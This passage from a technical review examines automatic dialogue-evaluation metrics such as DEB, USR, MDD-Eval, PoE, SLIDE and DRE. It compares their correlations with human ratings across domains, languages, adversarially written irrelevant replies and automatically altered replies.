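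A correlation also hides rare failures. Suppose a metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with human ratings on ordinary replies. If 1% of the replies were instead ones that people rate two standard deviations below average and the metric scores two above, the correlation would fall only to 0.54. Nearly all the replies in these studies were ordinary attempts by people or dialogue systems to continue a conversation, so even that small drop would not have appeared.

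## Performance on kinds of conversation not seen in training

DEB agrees with human raters better than USR does on everyday chat, but much less well on conversations about supplied facts. Zhang and colleagues cited this reversal as a reason for building MDD-Eval. The table shows turn-level Spearman correlations.

| Metric | Learned from | Everyday chat (DailyDialog) | Fact-based chat (Topical-Chat) |
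|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Reddit, then everyday chat | 0.486 | 0.116 |
| GRADE | Everyday chat | 0.533 | 0.217 |
| USR | Fact-based chat | 0.367 | 0.423 |

Each metric does best on conversations like those it was trained on. Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern with MAUDE, which was trained on PersonaChat. Its correlation with human ratings was about 0.30 on two sets of persona-based replies, but only 0.08 on Topical-Chat and −0.06 on EmpatheticDialogues. They point out that training data may not be the only cause, since developers also choose a metric's design and settings with particular test data in mind.

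The corpus alone doesn't determine the result, though. On three other sets of replies, all to DailyDialog conversations, MAUDE's correlations were 0.36, 0.06 and −0.07, and USR's ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The sets differed in their dialogue systems, raters and rating questions. A low correlation on a new dataset may therefore be due more to the replies than to the kind of conversation. The reversal is better evidence than a single low correlation, because a set that was simply harder would have lowered USR's correlation too.

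### MDD-Eval on six benchmarks

MDD-Eval's student model learns from replies in four corpora, labelled by a teacher model. Zhang and colleagues compared MDD-Eval with other metrics on six sets of rated replies, covering everyday chat, persona-based chat, fact-based chat, emotional conversations, films and Twitter. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.476, against 0.407 for DEB, 0.394 for GRADE and 0.358 for USR.

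Nearly all of MDD-Eval's lead over DEB comes from fact-based chat, where MDD-Eval reached 0.520 and DEB 0.116. Without that set, MDD-Eval averages 0.468 and DEB 0.465. The gain on fact-based chat is still useful, and it weakens one explanation for DEB's failure there, that DEB doesn't get the supplied fact as input, since MDD-Eval doesn't get it either.

The metrics may not have been tested on the same replies. For fact-based chat, emotional conversations and Twitter, the figures for DEB, GRADE and USR match Yeh and colleagues' to three decimal places, so they probably come from the replies that Yeh and colleagues used. Yeh and colleagues had 300 replies for fact-based chat and 40,000 for Twitter, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 360 and 9,990. *PoE* (2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, removes most of the doubt about fact-based chat. It compares the metrics on the same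 360 replies, rated for how well they maintain the context, and reports a correlation of 0.151 for DEB and 0.558 for a version of MDD-Eval.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conversations

All six benchmarks except the film and Twitter sets resemble the corpora that the student learned from. The table averages Zhang and colleagues' results separately for the two groups. The simplest student learns only from the pseudo-labels, and the full student also uses the masked-word and consistency losses.

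| Metric | Four familiar sets | Film and Twitter sets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.404 | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| GRADE | 0.408 | 0.367 | 0.394 |
| DEB | 0.394 | 0.432 | 0.407 |
| MDD-Eval's teacher | 0.398 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| Simplest student | 0.460 | 0.407 | 0.442 |
| Student with masked-word loss | 0.507 | 0.383 | 0.466 |
| Full student | 0.524 | 0.382 | 0.476 |

On the film and Twitter sets, the full student scores 0.382 and its teacher 0.316, so self-training helps even on kinds of conversation not seen in training. DEB scores higher than both, at 0.432. Zhang and colleagues call MDD-Eval robust across domains, but these results support only the narrower claim that it works well on the four kinds of conversation it was trained on. DEB may have had an advantage, since its Reddit data could have included talk about films, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

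The extra losses seem to involve a trade-off. They raise the average on the familiar sets from 0.460 to 0.524 but lower it on the two unfamiliar ones from 0.407 to 0.382. The full student does worse than the simplest one on three of the six benchmarks: emotional conversations (0.374 against 0.404), films (0.537 against 0.556) and Twitter (0.227 against 0.258). On the unfamiliar sets, the whole drop appears when the masked-word loss is added, plausibly because that loss adapts the student to the vocabulary and phrasing of its four training corpora. The drops are small, though, and each compares averages of five training runs, so it is hard to judge their reliability without knowing how much the runs varied.

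Two datasets are also weak evidence about unfamiliar conversation, and both have problems. Zhang and colleagues list only random sampling for the film set, and no dialogue system, so the main task there is probably to spot utterances that don't belong, which DEB learned to do on Reddit. The Twitter set may be mislabelled, because *PoE* lists a set with the same number of replies and the same average lengths under the name Reddit-DSTC7.

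Zhang and colleagues say that adding film and Twitter conversations to the training data would easily solve the problem. This might well raise the scores on those two domains, but only because the metric would have been trained on them. It would not help a developer working with some other kind of conversation.

### How Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues looked for datasets that covered many domains, had plenty of replies of widely varying quality, and showed reasonable agreement between raters. To avoid biased datasets, they also wanted ones on which most leading metrics had already achieved fairly good correlations.

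That requirement is a poor fit for a test of robustness because it can exclude the conversations on which existing metrics fail. A low correlation can indicate bad ratings, but checking whether raters agree is a more direct way to find them. Wide variation in quality also makes a high correlation easier to get.

Yeh and colleagues had found that most metrics did badly on FED and DSTC9, two collections of conversations with stronger chatbots. Neither is among the six benchmarks used to test MDD-Eval. *PoE* later included the single replies from FED, where the version of MDD-Eval it tested had a correlation of 0.266 with ratings of relevance, compared with 0.181 for DEB. MDD-Eval's correlation was still far below its average on the six benchmarks.

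### More conversations or better labels

To check whether MDD-Eval's lead came only from training on more kinds of conversation, Zhang and colleagues retrained three other metrics on all four corpora together, using each metric's usual method and no teacher. USL-H's average over the six benchmarks rose from 0.347 to 0.369, but GRADE's fell from 0.394 to 0.379 and USR's from 0.358 to 0.317. The researchers conclude that combining corpora isn't enough and that developers also need a way to filter out bad training examples.

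Pooling the training data lowered USR's average correlation but improved its results on four of the six benchmarks. The gains were on unfamiliar kinds of conversation, such as the film set, where its correlation rose from 0.366 to 0.505. Its correlation fell where it had been strongest, from 0.571 to 0.174 on persona-based chat and from 0.423 to 0.159 on fact-based chat. One possible reason is that USR takes a supplied fact or persona as input, which everyday and emotional conversations don't have. Training on so many examples without one may have made its models rely less on that input.

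*PoE* repeated the experiment with filtered data. It took replies from the same four corpora and from Reddit, altered many of them, and used DEB to label the results. It kept only the pairs that DEB labelled with at least 90% confidence, which left 2 million for training. The table gives average Spearman correlations on five sets that don't match any of the training corpora. For USR and USL-H, the table includes only the part of each metric that judges whether a reply fits the context.

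| Metric | Original training data | *PoE*'s training data |
|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.209 | 0.366 |
| GRADE | 0.296 | 0.324 |
| USL-H | 0.334 | 0.347 |

This time all three metrics improved, which suggests that label quality matters. But the new data also included text from Reddit and many more altered replies, and these could also explain the improvement.

The paper's own metric, also called PoE, scored 0.429 on the same five sets. It has one shared language model and a small add-on module for each of the five training corpora. For an unfamiliar conversation, it runs all five modules and averages their scores. A model trained on the same data without the modules scored 0.403, and DEB scored 0.368, so more than half of PoE's lead over DEB remains without the modules.

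The version of MDD-Eval in this test, which a caption describes as trained on PoE's data, averaged 0.357 across the five sets, slightly below DEB. Without the film set and its randomly sampled replies, MDD-Eval is slightly ahead, averaging 0.314 to DEB's 0.298. DEB's advantage on unfamiliar conversations therefore depends heavily on a set that resembles its own training task.

### Mistakes on familiar conversations

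MDD-Eval also makes errors in familiar domains. In Zhang and colleagues' case study, it gave a high score to the response "I do n't know" in an everyday conversation, the kind closest to its teacher model's training data.

MDD-Eval gave a high score to a reply that mentioned a book store, although the conversation was about a bus pass. Zhang and colleagues think the metric relied too much on the utterance just before the reply and missed the subject of the conversation. Training on more domains wouldn't necessarily correct this mistake or the mistake of rating evasive answers as relevant. If the teacher model also labels evasive answers relevant in conversations about films or software, the student model just gets more examples of the same error.

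### DEB against random replies

Sai and colleagues tested DEB on three corpora that they hadn't used to train it, again with random negatives as the wrong replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that DEB and RUBER classified correctly. The RUBER results are for its large version, except where the standard version is noted. Guessing would give about 50% if right and wrong replies are equally common.

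| Test conversations | DEB | RUBER |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog++ (familiar) | 88.27% | 82.36% (large) |
| Twitter | 82.71% | 77.18% (large) |
| PersonaChat | 78.55% | 62.32% (large) |
| Holl-E | 62.74% | 55.94% (large), 54.83% (standard) |

The Twitter result fits Sai and colleagues' conclusion that DEB adapts easily to other datasets. The low score on Holl-E, a corpus of conversations about films in which people copied and edited material from a background document, fits it less well. Sai and colleagues attribute this score to the narrow subject. The wrong replies may also have been harder to detect, because a random utterance from a corpus entirely about films is usually about films too.

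Even the Twitter result is weak evidence of how well DEB grades replies. DEB classified 83% of replies correctly when the wrong ones came from unrelated conversations, but in Yeh and colleagues' tests, its correlation with ratings of machine-written replies on Twitter was only 0.214. Those replies were attempts to answer the tweet, so a metric had to measure their quality, not just detect whether they belonged to the conversation.

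### Other languages

A conversation can also differ from the training data in its language. In *xDial-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 18 English datasets into nine languages and kept the original human ratings. The table gives the metrics' Pearson correlations with the relevance ratings, averaged over the 12 datasets of single replies.

| Scorer | English | Chinese | Korean | Hindi | Average of ten languages |
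|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE, fine-tuned in English | 0.487 | 0.444 | 0.425 | 0.359 | 0.439 |
| Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned in English | 0.499 | 0.347 | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.330 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.365 | 0.346 | 0.424 |
| LLaMA-2-7B and PoE averaged, both fine-tuned in ten languages | 0.558 | 0.498 | 0.455 | 0.406 | 0.489 |

For this test, the researchers rebuilt PoE on XLM-R, a language model pretrained on many languages. Fine-tuning it on dialogue in all ten languages (0.431) was no better than fine-tuning it on English alone (0.439). Pretraining had already covered the other languages, and what the model learned about judging English replies largely carried over to them. Alpaca-7B is based on a model pretrained mainly on English, and its correlation was only a third as high in Hindi as in English.

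Poor translation may account for some of the decline. Bilingual speakers rated samples of the translations from 1 to 5, and the lowest averages were for Hindi (4.17), Korean, Japanese and Arabic. PoE did worst in the same four languages. If a translation spoils a good reply, a lower score is correct, but it no longer matches the rating of the English original.

Translated tests also leave out the mistakes that chatbots make when they write in another language. For example, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, found Chinese and English words in German replies from the Qwen family of models.

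The 2023 competition DSTC11 included some conversations originally held in Chinese, as well as translations. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that no existing metric had been thoroughly tested in several languages. Their own test set had 2,292 replies in English and 2,159 in Chinese but only 388 in Spanish. The winning entry combined trained metrics with a prompted language model, as Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) describe in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*.

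### Replies from newer chatbots

Most replies in these benchmarks come from systems that developers no longer use. According to *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024), many of these replies are so poor that a metric can easily identify them. Current chatbots nearly always write fluent and relevant replies, so these qualities no longer distinguish systems well. *Soda-Eval* (2024) similarly argues that developers have mostly tuned their metrics to predict qualities that no longer matter.

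USR, DEB and MDD-Eval mainly measure whether a reply fits its context. If one of them did this perfectly for a new chatbot whose replies all fit, it would give them all high scores, including any that were unkind, contradictory or factually wrong. This problem is separate from unfamiliar topics or languages, and training on newer conversations wouldn't help unless the training labels also covered those faults.

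Prompted judges can look for such faults, but they also have trouble with newer chatbots. In DSTC12, correlations with human ratings were much lower on the test conversations, from late 2024, than on the development conversations, from 2023 and early 2024. Mendonça and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the scorers' preference for Mistral's chatbot.

*MEDAL* provides more detailed evidence from Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. The researchers had language models play the user and talk to eight open chatbots, writing directly in each language. People with a background in linguistics then annotated 600 of the conversations, marking which of eight faults the chatbot showed and rating each conversation overall. The researchers gave the same task to judges including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

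The judges were about as good as people at recognising conversations without a given fault. They were much worse at finding the faults themselves, which the researchers measured with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and R is the share of the real faults that it flags. Suppose people mark 20 conversations as lacking empathy, and a judge marks 16, of which 7 are among the 20. Then P is 0.44, R is 0.35 and F1 is 0.39. Even the best judges scored below 0.4 on missing empathy and poor common sense, but they came close to human performance on factual errors, repetition and unintelligible text.

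Judges that reason before answering usually did better than similar models that don't, mainly because they found more of the faults. Among OpenAI's models, though, there was little difference between the two kinds. OpenAI's o3 had the highest correlation with the overall ratings. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since replaced them, so the exact scores are out of date.

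Some faults may have been harder to find because language models played the users. Real users often complain when a chatbot says something insensitive, which gives a judge a clue, but language models rarely do. The choice of conversations probably made faults easier to find. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for faults in about 36,000 conversations and picked the 600 from its results, so faults that GPT-4.1 tends to miss are under-represented. If other judges miss the same faults, their scores on *MEDAL* are too high.

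## Tests with irrelevant replies written to look relevant

DEB classifies 88% of replies correctly when the irrelevant ones come at random from other conversations. Its accuracy drops to 67% when people write the irrelevant replies and reuse words from the context. Both figures come from DailyDialog++, the dataset Sai and colleagues built.

### How people wrote the bad replies

DailyDialog++ has 19,071 contexts from everyday conversations, each with five good replies. For 11,429 of them, it also has five adversarial negatives, which are irrelevant replies written to look relevant. To write these, people picked words from the context and used either those words or related ones, such as synonyms, antonyms and words that often occur near them. A context about acrobatics, for instance, might lead to a reply about flexibility or injuries. Two other people checked each reply and removed or rewrote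 any that could pass as an answer, and one more person made a final check.

In one context, a speaker calls push-ups a piece of cake and adds, "Believe it or not, I can do 30 push-ups a minute." The other speaker says this is impossible.

| Good replies | Adversarial negatives |
|---|---|
| Watch me do it. | Push up the window and look out for a minute |
| Start your timer, here we go. | Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym? |
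| You don't believe me, do you? | I have enough time for my treadmill exercises |
| That's because you can't do it. | Are you asking me to do 40 squats? |

Two of the bad replies take whole phrases from the conversation, and the other two keep only its theme. The good replies reuse much less. (The line about squats could just about pass as a joke, so the labels aren't beyond dispute.)

### What DEB accepts

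Sai and colleagues tested four metrics on equal numbers of good and bad replies, counting any score above 0.5 as acceptance. None of the four had been trained on adversarial negatives. The paper reports each metric's accuracy and the share of good replies it accepted. Accuracy is the average of that share and the share of bad replies rejected, so the rejection share can be calculated. On adversarial negatives, DEB had an accuracy of 66.75% and accepted 87.9% of good replies, so it rejected 45.6% of the bad ones.

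| Metric | Good replies accepted | Random negatives rejected | Adversarial negatives rejected | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | 87.9% | 88.6% | 45.6% | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| RUBER-Large | 81.7% | 83.0% | 56.2% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER | 77.5% | 78.9% | 52.4% | 78.2% | 65.0% |
| BERT+DNN | 93.5% | 55.8% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 60.1% |

DEB accepted more than half of the adversarial negatives in the test set (about 3,100 of 5,710), which is worse than random guessing. Its overall accuracy is above 50% only because it accepts nearly nine in ten good replies.

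RUBER-Large has the highest accuracy on adversarial negatives, even though it was trained on far less Reddit data than DEB. Its rejection rate is 11 percentage points higher than DEB's on adversarial negatives but also 6 points higher on good replies, so a different threshold might reverse their ranking. BERT+DNN, which trains only a small network on top of a fixed BERT, accepts nearly everything, including 73% of the adversarial negatives.

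### Shared words as a shortcut

The likely cause is the training task, since a metric can reject most random negatives by topic alone. Suppose that 85% of good replies share a topic with the context, compared with 10% of random negatives and all adversarial ones. A metric that accepted every reply on the same topic would have an accuracy of (85 + 90) / 2 = 87.5% with random negatives and (85 + 0) / 2 = 42.5% with adversarial ones. DEB does much better than 42.5%, so it must use more than topic, but its accuracy also drops with adversarial negatives.

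In a cleaner demonstration, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022, *PNEG*) trained BERT with random negatives on PersonaChat and had it choose the right reply from six candidates. It chose correctly 81.5% of the time when the wrong candidates were random, but only 31.6% of the time when they included a line copied from the conversation. In most of the additional errors, BERT must have chosen the copied line, which overlaps with the context as much as a reply can.

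Relying on shared topic words also lowers the scores of good replies that use different words. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) found in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that models gave low scores to valid but indirect answers. For example, "It is supposed to rain this week" makes sense to a person as a reply to "Will you join us for the concert?", but it shares no topic words with the question.

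More training data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Training on Reddit raised BERT's accuracy on random negatives by 11.5 points, but on adversarial ones by only 1.7 points, from 58.10% to 59.82%. Fine-tuning on DailyDialog++ with random negatives then added another 6.9 points on the adversarial test, but the improvement over the two steps came entirely from accepting more good replies. Sai and colleagues report that the original BERT accepted just over 52% of the adversarial negatives, so it rejected nearly 48%, slightly more than the finished DEB does. Its accuracy implies that it accepted about 68% of the good replies, against DEB's 88%.

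Sai and colleagues also measured how DEB arranges replies in its final vector space. They used conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector in a set and the set's mean:

conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(v<sub>i</sub>, v̄)

Identical vectors have a conicity of 1, and two vectors at right angles have a conicity of 0.71. After the Reddit stage, the good replies to a context had an average conicity of 0.89, so they lay close together. Adding the random negatives lowered it to 0.59, but adding the adversarial ones lowered it only to 0.74, which suggests that the adversarial negatives lay nearer to the good replies. Part of the difference may arise because random negatives come from unrelated conversations and may be scattered among themselves, which by itself would lower the conicity.

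After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.86 for good replies, 0.37 with random negatives added and 0.35 with adversarial ones. The paper doesn't specify which negatives this version was trained on. They probably included some adversarial ones, because it would be odd for a model that accepts more than half of the adversarial negatives to show such a clear separation.

### Training on adversarial negatives

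The obvious remedy is to train on such replies. Each table cell gives accuracy with random negatives first and with adversarial ones second.

| Metric | Trained on random negatives | Trained on adversarial negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | 88.3% / 66.8% | 86.2% / 82.0% | 88.7% / 92.7% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% / 68.9% | 64.0% / 90.5% | 79.9% / 86.5% |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% / 60.1% | 60.5% / 87.7% | 73.9% / 86.6% |

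When trained on both random and adversarial negatives, DEB reached 92.65% on the adversarial test and did no worse on the random one. Adding only 1% of the adversarial data, or 500 replies to 100 contexts, raised the share of adversarial negatives it rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%, though it also rejected slightly more good replies.

### Relevance or the writers' habits

These results don't prove that the metrics learned to judge relevance. The same group of people wrote the adversarial negatives for training and testing, following the same instructions, so a metric could learn to recognise how they write.

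When RUBER-Large and BERT+DNN were trained only on adversarial negatives, their accuracy on random negatives fell to 64% and 60%, respectively. This is the strongest reason to doubt that they learned to judge relevance, because a reply from an unrelated conversation is even less relevant than one that reuses words from the context, and should be easy to reject. DEB's accuracy did not fall as sharply, perhaps because it had already been trained on hundreds of millions of random negatives from Reddit.

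DEB shows a milder version of the same pattern. After training on both random and adversarial negatives, it scored 92.65% accuracy on the adversarial test and 88.67% on the random one. The good replies are the same in both tests, so this 4-point difference means that DEB rejected adversarial negatives, which were meant to be harder, about 8 points more often than random ones. About 5% of the random negatives fit the context by accident, which is too few to explain the whole gap.

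The adversarial negatives differ from the good replies in ways that don't depend on the context. They are longer, with an average of 13.8 words compared with 10.1, and many are complete statements that need no conversation around them. One context ends with an offer to clean the table after someone else washes the dishes, and a writer responded with "I gifted a sink to my friend for his house warming ceremony." In another, a man proposes marriage for the sixth time, and the response begins "Follow these five tips" and promises a winning project proposal. A metric could learn to reject statements like these without comparing them with the context. Training a classifier on the replies alone would test this. Good accuracy would show that the two kinds can be separated without the context. Sai and colleagues don't report such a test.

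Lee and colleagues found some evidence of more general learning. They showed GPT-3 a few contexts from DailyDialog++ with their adversarial negatives and had it write new negatives for other contexts. Training on these raised BERT's success rate on the adversarial test, where it again chose from six candidates, from 67.4% to 93.7%, compared with 95.4% after training on the human-written negatives. Drawing GPT-3's examples from nine contexts worked almost as well as drawing them from all 9,259 in the training set, so what GPT-3 learned from them must be simple.

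They then used the same method on PersonaChat, where the misleading wrong reply is a line copied from the conversation. BERT's success rate rose from 31.6% to 68.4%. The copied lines didn't come from the DailyDialog++ writers, so those writers' habits can't explain the gain. But success with random candidates fell from 81.5% to 77.4%. BERT may have partly replaced one shortcut with another by learning to treat shared words as a sign of a wrong reply. Lee and colleagues list this fall as a limitation of their method.

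### Adversarial negatives written by programs

Paying people to write thousands of bad replies is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of producing them automatically. The first is mask-and-fill, which MDD-Eval's developers also used. Gupta and colleagues blanked out words in the true reply, in a line from the context or in a similar reply, and had a language model fill the blanks based on an unrelated conversation. For example, "I enjoyed a lot at the hotels" might become "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage".

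The second method trains a GPT-2 model to write a reply from a context and some keywords. The researchers then give it keywords from one conversation and the context of another. It replied to "How long did it take you to get your license?" with "We will bring our license and documents." A version called Key-sem also replaces about half of the keywords with related words, so the replies can overlap in theme without repeating a word.

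The irrelevant replies were meant to contain mistakes that dialogue systems make, such as a wrong person or time, a contradiction, or a line that belongs to the other speaker. For example, if an interviewer asks what starting salary a candidate expects, the reply "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary" is on topic but is something the interviewer would say.

The table shows results for BERT trained on random negatives and one other kind. The last column gives the Spearman correlation with people's ratings of 1,500 DailyDialog replies, most of them from dialogue systems.

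| Additional negatives | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, random | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.313 |
| True replies with names, numbers or pronouns swapped | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.388 |
| Utterances retrieved for their shared words | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.350 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.361 |
| Key-sem | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.401 |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.371 |

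On the adversarial test, both methods came within about four points of the human-written negatives, which had the advantage because the people who wrote them also wrote the test.

The order changes on the ratings, which matter more to a developer. Key-sem did best, and swapping names and numbers came second even though it hadn't helped at all on the adversarial test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real systems make more factual errors and contradictions than the human writers did. A high score on DailyDialog++'s adversarial negatives is therefore a poor guide to how well a metric will grade real output. However, Key-sem beat the human-written negatives by only 0.03, so the ranking may not hold on other replies.

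The BERT model in the first row, trained without adversarial negatives, reached 77.8% on the adversarial test. That is 11 points above DEB, even though the model hadn't been trained on Reddit. It did, however, receive information about which speaker said what, and it had been trained to predict masked words in the same corpus. Training on random negatives clearly leaves a weakness, but the size of that weakness also depends on other choices.

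Retrieval can select acceptable replies as negatives. Three people checked 500 negatives of each kind and found ten acceptable replies among the retrieved ones, compared with four from Key-sem, three from mask-and-fill and two from the human writers. A better search would find more replies that fit, and the metric would then learn to reject them.

### Mistakes by a working chatbot

*A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on artificial negatives helps a model handle real mistakes. The researchers took conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot that produces several candidate replies per turn, some from templates and some from language models. Annotators marked each candidate as appropriate or not. The researchers trained BERT with different kinds of negatives and measured how often its first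 choice was appropriate.

| Negatives used in training | First choice appropriate |
|---|---|
| Random, from other conversations | 48.8% |
| Mask-and-fill | 53.2% |
| Utterances similar to the true reply | 53.3% |
| The chatbot's own bad replies, as marked by people | 62.8% |

About a third of the test replies were appropriate, so a random choice would often have succeeded. Mask-and-fill closed less than a third of the gap between random negatives and real mistakes, whereas on DailyDialog++ it had closed most of the gap between random and human-written negatives.

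However, the real mistakes had the advantage of coming from the same chatbot as the test replies, so BERT could have learned which of the chatbot's components tends to go wrong. That is useful to a developer who keeps working on that chatbot, but it might not help with another.

### Prompted judges and good replies

Language models not trained on DailyDialog++ make the opposite kind of error. Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini to classify the dataset's good replies and adversarial negatives in *SLIDE* (2024), and added Claude 3 in *DRE* (2025). The small model in the last row is their own, and they trained it on the dataset's adversarial negatives.

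| Scorer | Good replies accepted | Adversarial negatives rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3 | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

GPT-4 rejected 97% of the adversarial negatives, compared with 46% for DEB without adversarial training, so shared words rarely led it to accept an irrelevant reply. But it also rejected one good reply in five. In one conversation, someone explains when the Dragon Boat Festival takes place, and the reply is "I did not hear about that." People gave this reply an average of 4.70 out of 5, while two GPT-4 judges with different prompts gave it 2.25 and 2.75. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be less strict.

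Which error matters more depends on the system a developer is testing. Suppose 95 of a chatbot's 100 replies are good and the other five resemble adversarial negatives. At the rates above, DEB would wrongly reject 11 or 12 good replies and accept about three bad ones, for about 14 errors. GPT-4 would catch nearly all the bad replies but wrongly reject about 19 good ones, so it would make more errors on this chatbot despite doing far better on the adversarial test.

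*Emphasising Structured Information* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared USR, DEB, MDD-Eval and prompted judges on the same replies from DailyDialog++, using 400 context-reply pairs with random negatives and 400 with adversarial ones. Pearson correlations with human ratings hardly differed between the two sets: 0.26 on the random set and 0.23 on the adversarial set for USR, 0.32 and 0.35 for DEB, 0.28 and 0.30 for MDD-Eval, and 0.43 on both for a GPT-4 judge.

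This seems to contradict Sai and colleagues' results for DEB. This may be because Yang and colleagues used the version trained on adversarial negatives, since they describe DEB as having learned from them. Yang and colleagues' statistics also contain errors. They report a p-value of 0.42 for MDD-Eval's correlation of 0.30, but a correlation that size over 400 pairs would have a p-value below one in a million. It would be unwise to rely on small differences in these figures.

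### SLIDE and DRE

Since the small model accepts more good replies and the large ones reject more bad ones, SLIDE combines them. The small model is a 66-million-parameter relative of BERT. It turns the context and the reply into vectors. Training with a margin loss like RUBER's pulls good replies towards the context and pushes adversarial negatives away. The researchers also split each reply's vector into a part that helps to classify the reply and a part that they treat as noise, and keep only the useful part. A classifier then estimates the probability s<sub>p</sub> that the reply is good. With s<sub>d</sub> as the distance between the context and the reply, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the small model's score is

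small score = 1 − s<sub>d</sub> + s<sub>p</sub>

SLIDE uses the small model's score alone if it is at least 0.5. If both that score and the language model's rating are below 0.5, SLIDE uses the rating. Otherwise, it averages the two.

Under this rule, GPT-4 can't correct the small model when the small model has accepted a bad reply. Suppose an adversarial negative has a distance of 0.6 and a probability of 0.2. The small model's score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, and that is the final score even if GPT-4 rates the reply 0.1.

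Zhao and colleagues tested SLIDE on 600 context-reply pairs from each of three corpora. Three people had rated the pairs. PersonaChat and Topical-Chat had no adversarial negatives, so GPT-4 wrote both the good and the bad replies for them. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings.

| Scorer | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
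| GPT-4 alone | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| SLIDE with GPT-4 | 0.773 | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| Gemini alone | 0.660 | 0.719 | 0.701 |
| SLIDE with Gemini | 0.760 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

SLIDE clearly helps on DailyDialog++, the only one of the three corpora with human-written adversarial negatives. On the other two, SLIDE with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, and on Topical-Chat it did worse than either of its parts. Zhao and colleagues point out that GPT-4 has an advantage when it judges replies it wrote. That advantage can't explain why SLIDE also lowered Gemini's result on PersonaChat.

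DRE replaces the fixed rule with two steps. The language model first gets the small model's outputs in its prompt, along with a note on how accurate each model is. It returns a rating and an estimate of how much the small model influenced it. DRE then multiplies the rating by the small score. (The text of the paper includes the influence estimate in this multiplier, but the final formula leaves it out.)

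Most of the improvement in the commercial models comes from the multiplication. On DailyDialog++, Claude 3's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.670 on its own. It fell to 0.617 with only the extra information in the prompt, and rose to 0.742 with only the multiplication and 0.753 with both. The pattern was the same for Gemini.

Much of this gain may come from the small model, which alone scored 0.728 on DailyDialog++ in the SLIDE paper. On the same dataset, DRE scored between 0.744 and 0.753 with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or Gemini. With the open models Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, DRE scored only 0.694 to 0.703, which is lower than the small model's score without them.

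Zhao and colleagues tested whether DRE carries over to other conversations by training the small model only on DailyDialog++, then using DRE with the three open models on PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. The correlations rose in all six cases, by 0.005 to 0.097. However, GPT-4 had written those test replies from instructions and examples taken from DailyDialog++, which weakens the evidence of transfer because the small model had probably seen replies that were irrelevant in the same way, even though the topics were new to it.

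## Tests with automatically altered replies

A short script can easily alter thousands of good replies, for example by reversing their words. A useful test includes both damaging changes, which should lower the metric's score, and harmless ones, which should leave it about the same.

### ADEM's narrow range of scores

In 2019, Sai and colleagues altered gold replies from Twitter conversations and scored the altered replies with ADEM, the 2017 metric trained on human ratings. Every original reply had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. For some alterations, the researchers also had people rate 150 of the altered replies.

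| Alteration | Mean ADEM score | Altered reply scored higher than the original | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | – | 4 or more |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% | 4.83 |
| 25 common words removed ("the", "is" and so on) | 2.80 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Longer list of common words removed | 2.69 | 38% | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 57% | 2.78 |
| Only nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% | – |
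| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% | – |
| Replaced by "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% | – |

Apart from the stock reply in the last row, ADEM's averages all lie between 2.69 and 2.85, while the human ratings range from 2.78 to 4.83. Using the stock reply, "fantastic! how are you?", for every message gets a higher average ADEM score than the gold replies written by people.

ADEM compares each reply with the gold reply. The intact replies in this test were identical to the gold replies, but they averaged only 2.75. In one example, the gold reply to an invitation to watch a film is "will it rain tonight?" ADEM gave that exact reply 2.22 and the same reply with its words reversed, "? tonight rain it will", 2.70.

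With the context and the gold reply fixed, ADEM's formula reduces to

score = **a**ᵀ**r̂** − b

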